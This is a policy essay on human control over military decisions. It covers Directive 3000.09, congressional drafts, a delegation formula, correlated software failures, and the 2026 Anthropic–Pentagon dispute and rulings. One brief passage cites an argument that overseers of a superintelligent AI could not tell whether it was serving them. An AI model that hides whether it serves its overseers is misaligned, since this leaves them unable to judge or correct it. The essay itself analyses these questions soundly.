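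Power cuts seem well suited to rules, because shortages recur in similar forms and engineers know beforehand where the hospitals are. Unidentified aircraft are less suited to them, because the signs that distinguish an attacker from an airliner vary with the place and the enemy. Writing rules for autonomous weapons is especially difficult while international forums, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March, have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

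Nuclear launch is an exception to Kaplow's point about frequency, which would otherwise favor a standard for a law that people may never apply. A standard depends on somebody judging the decision afterwards, and that would be of little use after a nuclear war. Supporters of general standards can therefore accept a flat prohibition in this case without being inconsistent.

### Directive 3000.09

The US standard appears in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator" and "fielding", but not this phrase.

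*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard requires human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. For example, a person might study an area, decide to release the weapon there, and leave it to operate by itself.

The terms that the directive does define have more practical effect, because they determine who must approve a weapon. An operator may select a specific group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when an officer sends it against a column of tanks on a certain road, and autonomous when the officer sends it to destroy any tank of a certain model.

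Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, it must come from the under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. The reviewers have to verify, among other things, that:

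- the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise stop or get new instructions;
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures;
- trained operators can understand it and switch it off;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires both approvals again.

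Many weapons do not go through this process. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, the supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles that the 2012 version already allowed, similar defences for deployed drones, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive itself does not apply to cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A battery at a base could fire automatically at incoming rockets, with an officer watching, without senior approval. If the army wanted it to search for and attack the launchers by itself, it would need both approvals or a waiver.

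In Kaplow's terms, the directive has fairly precise rules about who must approve a weapon and a loose standard for the human role they must approve. It bans no type of autonomous weapon. The CSIS paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the January 2023 revision, calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous" and notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. That revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

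Even Pentagon officials describe the policy inconsistently. In June 2026 one of them told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, calls that requirement a myth. When a standard is vague, people can read into it what they expect to find.

The directive also has a gap where software chooses targets for other weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that such software meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on who selects and attacks a target, not on the system's physical form. But in practice people apply it to the drone or missile. If software assigned targets to a hundred drones, reviewers might examine the drones and miss the program that chose the targets. CSIS would rewrite the definition to cover this software. It also favours faster adoption of autonomy, so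 its criticism does not come from general opposition to these weapons.

Maven would fall outside even the wider definition as long as a person orders each strike. Early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. A perfect review of the missile would not have prevented that mistake. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, has asked the Pentagon how it will prevent AI targeting recommendations, as well as autonomous weapons, from killing US troops.

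### An order to rewrite it

Gallego sent those questions on 12 June, a week after President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order's 90-day deadline passed in early September. As of early December, the January 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have made unpublished changes.

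The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable" and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A weapon that acts under supervision could meet that definition, so the requirement would not force the Pentagon to keep a human in the loop. Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability inside the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

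The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year, the first fixed review schedule the directive has had. This meets Rounds's objection, since officials can correct the policy before it becomes badly outdated. But it also gives them a yearly chance to loosen the policy without a vote in Congress.

Gallego feared that a rushed revision would weaken testing and review, and so lead to the deaths of US troops or civilians. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not received an answer.

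Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. As Basumallik and colleagues recount, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing for the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. These requirements help committees see how officials apply the standard, but they do not specify which levels of human judgment are appropriate.

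### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write the standard into law. It approved its draft of the annual defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS found no detail in the draft about what that judgment should look like.

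The draft is more specific about the equipment that supports human judgment. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in its actions or end them, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The system would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The draft would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and establish a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

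Besides banning AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the draft prohibits using it to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It also forbids applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The nuclear ban is a rule in Kaplow's sense. The lethal force clause is a standard, though it is phrased like a rule, because officials must decide what level of human judgment is appropriate before they can apply it.

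The records may matter most. When courts apply a standard, their judgments become precedents, and after enough cases people can predict the next decision almost as well as if they had a rule. The Pentagon's reviewers publish no such judgments. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Targeting records and a list of near misses would at least give investigators and commanders some cases to learn from, even if most stayed secret.

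The draft assigns the required testing to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office may lack the staff for it. That same year, the department proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

Supervision could be hard to require in practice. According to CSIS, most drones need a continuous radio link to an operator, and an enemy who jams the link can make them useless. Autonomy is attractive partly because it would let a drone carry on without the link, but the operator couldn't supervise it while out of contact. A law that required constant contact would rule out such weapons, while one that accepted a preset time limit as a way to end an attack would allow them. Congress would do better to decide this in the law itself than to leave it to the officials who buy the drones.

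Most of the draft comes from a bill that senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted the text into the base draft of the defence bill. Substantial parts come from a separate proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, also Democrats. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, was behind the measure on "ultimate human responsibility". The draft also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI, which may help explain why both parties could support it.

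The draft did not become law in the months that followed. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin considering the bill, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). A new House text followed on 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The section headings in its procurement and research titles show no counterpart to the committee's framework. But the Senate bill's contents list shows that it did not put the framework in those titles either (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026), so the missing headings are not evidence that negotiators dropped it. It is not yet clear which of the committee's AI provisions the final act will keep.

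### Judgment or control

Critics object that an undefined standard permits almost anything. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean that a person examines every target, or that a general approved the operation a week earlier. The officials who decide which meaning applies work for the department that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) says the directive seems designed to make these weapons easier to field.

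In a hypothetical case, a commander releases 200 drones over an area 20 kilometres across, for six hours, to attack anything their software classifies as an armoured vehicle. Nobody sees a target before a drone hits it. Because nobody has selected a specific group of vehicles, the drones are autonomous weapons and need senior approval. The reviewers would check whether the drones stay inside the area, stop on time and limit the risk to everything that is not a target. If satisfied, they could approve the drones and treat the commander's decision to release them as the appropriate human judgment.

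So the objection is partly right. The directive limits weapons, since a drone that strayed from the area or ignored its deadline should fail the review. It limits commanders much less, because its tests mostly compare what the weapon does with what the commander intended. A commander who intended something reckless would have to be stopped by other means, such as the law of war and the rules of engagement, which the directive also requires people to follow.

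The main alternative is *meaningful human control*. It requires that a person understand a use of force, be able to influence it and be accountable for it, though its supporters disagree about the details. The 200 drones would fail a strict version because nobody knows what each one is about to hit. They might pass a looser version if the commander knew there were no civilians in the area and could call them back.

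In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt this standard for all AI that helps to develop, select or attack targets, and to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. That distinction depends on which process people choose to consider. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. The same confusion arises when a pilot gives general orders to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside.

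DiNapoli also objects that the idea of a "human in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of human involvement, so a person who approves forty targets without looking at them still counts. In DiNapoli's view, the idea draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the system, encourages policymakers simply to insert a person near the end of the process, and poorly describes how people and machines work together in complex systems.

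These criticisms weaken the case for a simple rule that a human must approve every strike, and they support a flexible standard. DiNapoli accepts that people can establish control by various means and at different stages, and argues that the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, though in a disjointed way. If so, adopting that phrase would not greatly change what US forces may do with their weapons. It would have more effect on target development, where systems like Maven are used and where DiNapoli finds a regulatory gap.

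Defenders of the current wording can reply that judgment is different from control and matters more. A pilot can have full control of a bomb and still aim it by hand at the wrong building. A soldier may judge a target carefully but be unable to steer the homing missile after firing it. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if procedures maximize the likelihood that only the chosen target is in view when the missile starts searching. Strictly requiring control throughout an attack would cast doubt on ordinary missiles that armies have used for decades.

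Horowitz adds that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. They have good reason to, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own troops. The incentive is weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians, and a reliable weapon can still hit a badly chosen target. Horowitz himself told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about the use of force.

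Both phrases are standards in Kaplow's sense, and "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". They differ in whether they set a minimum level of human involvement. Reviewers applying the US phrase may conclude that almost none is an appropriate level for a certain weapon once it is switched on. Meaningful human control requires that someone always understood the use of force and was able to influence it. That person could be the officer who switched on the ship's gun knowing what was in range, but it is hard to say who it would be for the 200 drones.

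A legislature could keep the flexible standard and add rules for the parts of the decision that hardly vary. It could require every release of an autonomous weapon to have a stated area, an end time and a commander who answers for it. These rules would be easy to apply, and new software would rarely make them obsolete. A minimum time for reviewing each target would be harder to write, because a ship's crew under attack and a planning staff need very different amounts of time.

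Congress could also make the standard more predictable by extending the duty that already covers waivers. For each weapon that passes senior review, the Pentagon would publish a short unclassified summary of the human role the reviewers accepted and their reasons, with technical limits kept in a secret annex. The summaries would serve as precedents. Without them, a duty to exercise judgment can become little more than a duty to have a policy. Montana's legislature made that change openly in its law on AI in infrastructure.

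## The case for giving decisions to whoever performs better

Some writers would assign decisions based on results, rather than starting from the role a person must play, as reserved decisions and general standards do. They would compare people and machines on each kind of decision and give it to whichever does less harm. They think a human role that makes the outcome worse has no value, and that more people die because of it whenever the machine is faster or more accurate.

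### Seconds to decide

In early 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen were firing ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea. The missiles flew at about 3,000 miles an hour. Admiral Cooper told CBS that a destroyer's captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot one down, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. The captain of the USS Mason said the crew could see a missile one to two minutes before it arrived.

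There is less time to respond when a missile is closer. The day before CBS visited the Mason, another destroyer had to use its last-resort gun against a cruise missile a mile away. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers that distance in six seconds. The most common gun of this type, the Phalanx, detects, tracks and fires by itself. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy created such weapons for responses that "exceed human reaction times". According to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, the Phalanx reaches only a couple of miles, and some supersonic missiles fly half a mile to a mile every second. Such a missile would hit the ship two to four seconds after coming into range.

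The Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile, takes 6 to 25 seconds to reach a target at its best ranges, so an officer who spends ten seconds confirming a threat may leave the missile too little time to intercept it. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the missile's fire control as automatic, with a crew "only to intervene".

The Red Sea also offers some evidence for the other side. People decided to fire the longer-range missiles, and four US warships shot down more than a dozen ballistic missiles that way. So 9 to 15 seconds can be enough for a practised crew, at least when few missiles arrive at once. The case for automation is much stronger in the last two miles, where it meets little opposition. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions about force,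 with an exemption for time-critical defences. Grid engineers likewise let automatic relays disconnect a faulty line before anyone could react.

### Frightened soldiers

Speed matters less when a soldier has to decide whether a man on a hillside is a fighter or a shepherd. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually do better at this too. He expects them to obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

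A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target, even if it may be destroyed while waiting. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites this as a suspected factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report abuses that they would keep quiet about.

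Arkin bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

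These figures show that the human standard is low, but not that a machine can beat it. Arkin lists several unsolved problems, including how to put the laws of war into a form that a machine can apply and how to distinguish combatants from civilians. In his reply, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow separates the difficulty of perception from that of context. Better cameras help with perception but much less with context, since a rifle looks the same whether its owner is guarding sheep, joining an attack or about to surrender.

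Arkin's argument also fits some crimes better than others. His reasons why people kill civilians include revenge and recklessness, which a machine without emotions might avoid. They also include ethnic cleansing and killing to gain a strategic advantage. Governments can order those crimes, and a robot is less likely than a soldier to refuse. Arkin also cites much-disputed interviews from the Second World War, in which only 15 percent of 400 US soldiers said they had fired at enemy positions, though 80 percent had had the chance. He treats this as a lack of aggression, but reluctance to kill also spares people.

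Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* argues that making military AI more predictable usually makes it less useful in battle. A commander who is losing may therefore switch the cautious robot that Arkin describes to a less cautious setting.

### A rule for delegating

People who judge by results can state their position as a rule. Delegate a decision to a machine when

*M* < *H* + *D*

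*M* is the machine's expected harm from error, the chance that it makes a mistake multiplied by the average harm a mistake does. In air defence, a mistake may be firing at something harmless or ignoring something dangerous. *H* is the same quantity for a person who decides in time. *D* is the expected harm from human delay, the chance that the person decides too late multiplied by the harm that follows.

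Because of *D*, the rule can give a decision to a machine that is less accurate than a person. Suppose every failure does one unit of harm. Software makes a mistake in 4 percent of attacks, while a crew makes a mistake in 2 percent and reacts too late in another 3 percent. Over 100 attacks, the software causes 4 units of harm and the crew causes 5, so the software should decide. For a drone that has an hour to look for tanks near a village, *D* is close to zero, so the software would have to be more accurate than the person to be given the decision.

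### When errors come together

Suppose a navy has 1,000 engagements a year, and its crews would err in 2 percent of them and its software in 1 percent. Even without counting delay, the software would make 10 mistakes a year on average, compared with 20 for the crews.

But two different machines can have the same average error rate of 1 percent. One might make about ten scattered mistakes every year, while the other makes no mistakes in 99 years out of 100 and gets every engagement wrong in the remaining year.

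| | Average mistakes per year | Mistakes in a one-in-a-hundred bad year | Average yearly harm, if harm grows with the square of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews, scattered mistakes | 20 | about 31 | 420 |
| Software, scattered mistakes | 10 | about 18 | 110 |
| Software, bunched mistakes | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The last column is based on the assumption that twice as many mistakes in a year do four times the harm. The formula is only an illustration, but something like it is plausible, because a fleet can absorb ten mistakes, while 1,000 might lose it the war or start another. Compared with the crews, the software with scattered mistakes then does about a quarter as much harm, and the software with bunched mistakes does about 24 times as much.

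The navy could not easily tell which software it had bought. The software whose mistakes come in bunches has a 90 percent chance of making none in its first ten years, and during those years it would look like the better product.

Copies of a program share its faults, so they tend to fail together. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas a flaw in one machine is probably present in every identical one. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault. In war, an enemy who learns to fool one machine can also fool its copies.

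The Patriot air-defence system had a shared fault of this kind in 1991. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for its calculations, and the error grew the longer the system stayed on. After 8 hours, the area of sky in which the radar looked for an incoming missile had shifted by 55 metres. After about 20 hours, the shift was large enough for the radar to miss the missile. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours, and the shift had reached 687 metres. The battery never engaged the Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 Americans in their barracks, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

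The fault was in the software, so any battery left running for four days would have become 687 metres less accurate. Human crews don't all develop the same error after working for the same length of time.

Defenders of delegation can answer that engineers can correct every copy of shared software at once, which nobody can do with soldiers. Israeli data had revealed the drift two weeks before the Dhahran attack, and the army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock, but users were warned only about "very long run times" and were not told how long was too long.

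People can also all make the same mistake when they share a doctrine or a bad map. The outdated data behind the strike on the Iranian girls' school could have misled any number of careful officers. People's errors will differ only if they have some independent source of information.

Buying AI systems from several suppliers protects against failure only to the extent that the systems fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 100 engagements will both fail in only one engagement in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but if they always fail together, the second adds no protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models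 had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. These numbers do not transfer from chatbots to radars tracking missiles, but they do show that having different suppliers is poor evidence that systems will fail independently.

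A better precaution is to limit what CNAS calls *damage potential*, the harm a system could do before a person can correct it. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that someone has chosen, while the Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same flaw made both mistake civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a civilian radar. A navy can also limit how many copies of a system it runs at once, or install updates on a few ships first.

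None of this refutes the rule, but it changes how to calculate *M*. The calculation has to cover all copies of the software together and include the worst year. Testing one machine on one ship will not produce that figure.

### Lessons from administrative law

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* draws preliminary lessons for AI from the conditions that US law attaches to the power Congress gives expert agencies. The paper is mostly about AI that helps govern other AI, but several of its lessons also apply to a missile battery.

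Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Machines can meet the first requirement fairly well because engineers can build in limits on area, time and type of target, though learned software may apply them oddly in new conditions. Only Congress can meet the second, by granting authority explicitly, however well the machine works.

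Agencies must also consider the evidence and give their true reasons, not a justification they invent afterwards. This lets judges check decisions they lack the expertise to make themselves. AI partly meets this requirement. It can keep a fuller record of its inputs than any official could, and the paper expresses hope that inspecting a model's internal workings or written reasoning will one day provide better assurance than people get from agencies. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is more cautious, noting that current methods identify individual features inside a model but do not explain its decisions. The old if-then rules of a ship's gun meet the requirement more easily than a modern learned system does.

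Before an agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. There is no time for comment once a missile is in flight, but people can comment beforehand on the criteria for firing, with the secret thresholds left out. Officials would have to run that process and answer the comments, whatever decisions the software makes later.

Limits on an agency's power to interpret its own mandate are harder to apply to software. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of the laws they administer. Suppose a statute allows software to fire only at missiles. The software has to classify each object, so its own classification determines whether it may fire. A person cannot check every classification in four seconds, so independent testers would have to check the classifier beforehand and investigators would have to review its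 decisions afterwards.

Finally, a legislature must be able to monitor the agency, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that this would fail with a superintelligent AI, because its overseers could no longer tell whether it was serving them. Overseers can still judge a ship's gun, since anyone can see whether the missile hit the ship, but a system that plans a whole campaign is harder to judge.

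Good performance does not settle who has the right to decide. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the step from knowing more to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Joseph Raz's theory, under which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, offers more support for machine authority. People must be able to assess the authority's record independently, but they need not understand its reasoning.

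### Measuring performance in war

For weapons, a reliable record of performance may not exist. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made the Patriot missile and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" By April 1992 the army put the success rate at about 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 percent.

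GAO concluded that nobody could know whether the other engagements had succeeded, because the army had not collected the data. The Patriots had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had refused to attach external ones for fear that they would shut the system down. Because estimates differed so widely even after the war, nobody could have reliably estimated *M* before it.

Peacetime testing shows less than one might expect about how a system will perform in a real attack. If a system completes 300 independent trials without a mistake, its makers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. But running 300 copies of the same program against the same simulated missile does not produce 300 independent trials, and a real enemy will try something the testers left out.

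Supporters of delegation reply that this uncertainty applies to people too. No navy has a measured error rate for its crews under fire, so it's unfair to demand one only for the machine. They would run the software alongside the crew without acting on its output, then compare what it would have done with what the crew did. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* adds that many common fears about such weapons don't account for the larger military process around them, in which other people and procedures can catch a mistake.

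Silent trials would work well for a base that faces rockets every week, but they would reveal little about the first hour of a war against a new enemy. Where neither *M* nor *H* is known, the rule cannot be applied, and a legislature still has to choose who decides in the meantime.

### Choices without a correct answer

Some military choices have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count errors in them. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) gave wartime scenarios to legal and moral experts from 11 countries, to military officers and to laypeople. The experts and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, but they did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths would be too many.

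Sulitzeanu-Kenan told CFHU, a Canadian group that supports the Hebrew University, that "nobody can actually say" what number to multiply a target's military value by to get the number of civilian deaths permitted. A machine could estimate civilian deaths more accurately than any officer and still have no correct limit to compare its estimate with. The rule itself has a similar gap, because somebody has to decide how to weigh the lives of a ship's sailors against those of an airliner's passengers before anyone can calculate *M* or *H* for the ship's defences.

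A supporter might answer that the present system is hardly better, since the outcome depends on which officer is on duty. Software that applied a single published number would at least be consistent, and citizens could argue about the number and change it.

That would be more open, but it fits the law badly. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* explains that heavy civilian losses can be lawful if the military gain is critical, while small losses can be unlawful if the objective is trivial. A published number would also show an enemy exactly how many civilians to place around a headquarters. It works better to divide the decision. The machine estimates how many people are in the building, which someone can check afterwards, and a person decides whether the target is worth the risk to those people.

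### Losing the skill to take a decision back

The rule treats *H* as fixed, but people get worse at work they no longer do. The best evidence so far comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics adopted AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. After adoption, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI.

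*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the study, found no other direct evidence of this loss of skill. The study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after and was not randomised, so seasonal effects or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. The danger may also be greater for a missile crew than the study suggests, because these doctors were still doing examinations every week, while a crew whose system always runs automatically may rarely make the decision itself.

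If people lose skill at decisions they delegate to software, delegation can change the comparison that justified it. Suppose a navy adopts software that errs in 1 percent of engagements because its crews err in 2 percent. After some years without practice, the crews err in 5 percent. Then the enemy changes its missiles, and the software's error rate rises to 3 percent. The navy would have rejected software with that error rate at the start, but if it gives decisions to whoever performs better, it will now keep it.

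Supporters can say that losing some skills is an ordinary part of progress. Few people mind that sailors are worse at navigating by the stars, and a navy that keeps a slower, less accurate crew in charge only to preserve its skill accepts extra deaths now to prepare for an emergency that may never come. Supporters can also propose training as a less harmful remedy. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommends structured programmes that teach doctors how their AI systems fail, and simulators let crews practise without risking a ship.

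This is a good answer if the navy includes practice in the cost of delegation. The crews' skill matters most when every copy of the software fails and there is nothing else to fall back on. A legislature could require crews to fight some exercises each year with the automatic mode switched off and to report their error rates to it. If those rates rose, the legislature would know that it was losing its ability to take the decision back, and it would still have time to have people retrained.

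## Who sets the limits: government, legislature or AI company

A contract may settle who makes a decision before a legislature that wants to keep control of it has acted. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over two contract terms that each restricted a military use of AI. Congress had not specifically banned either use.

### How the dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

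In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. Anthropic objected to surveillance because it believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to limit them.

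On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence (the administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

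Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses went beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

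On 2 March, the next business day, Michael wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. He mentioned that Anthropic's leadership had questioned how the military was using Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked this questioning to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal on the contract.

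Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

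### Two laws, two results

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
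| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
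| Result | The judge set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

Lin read the older law as covering hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the newer law. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, an industry group that backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a company that trains its product to refuse certain tasks does both, whatever its intentions.

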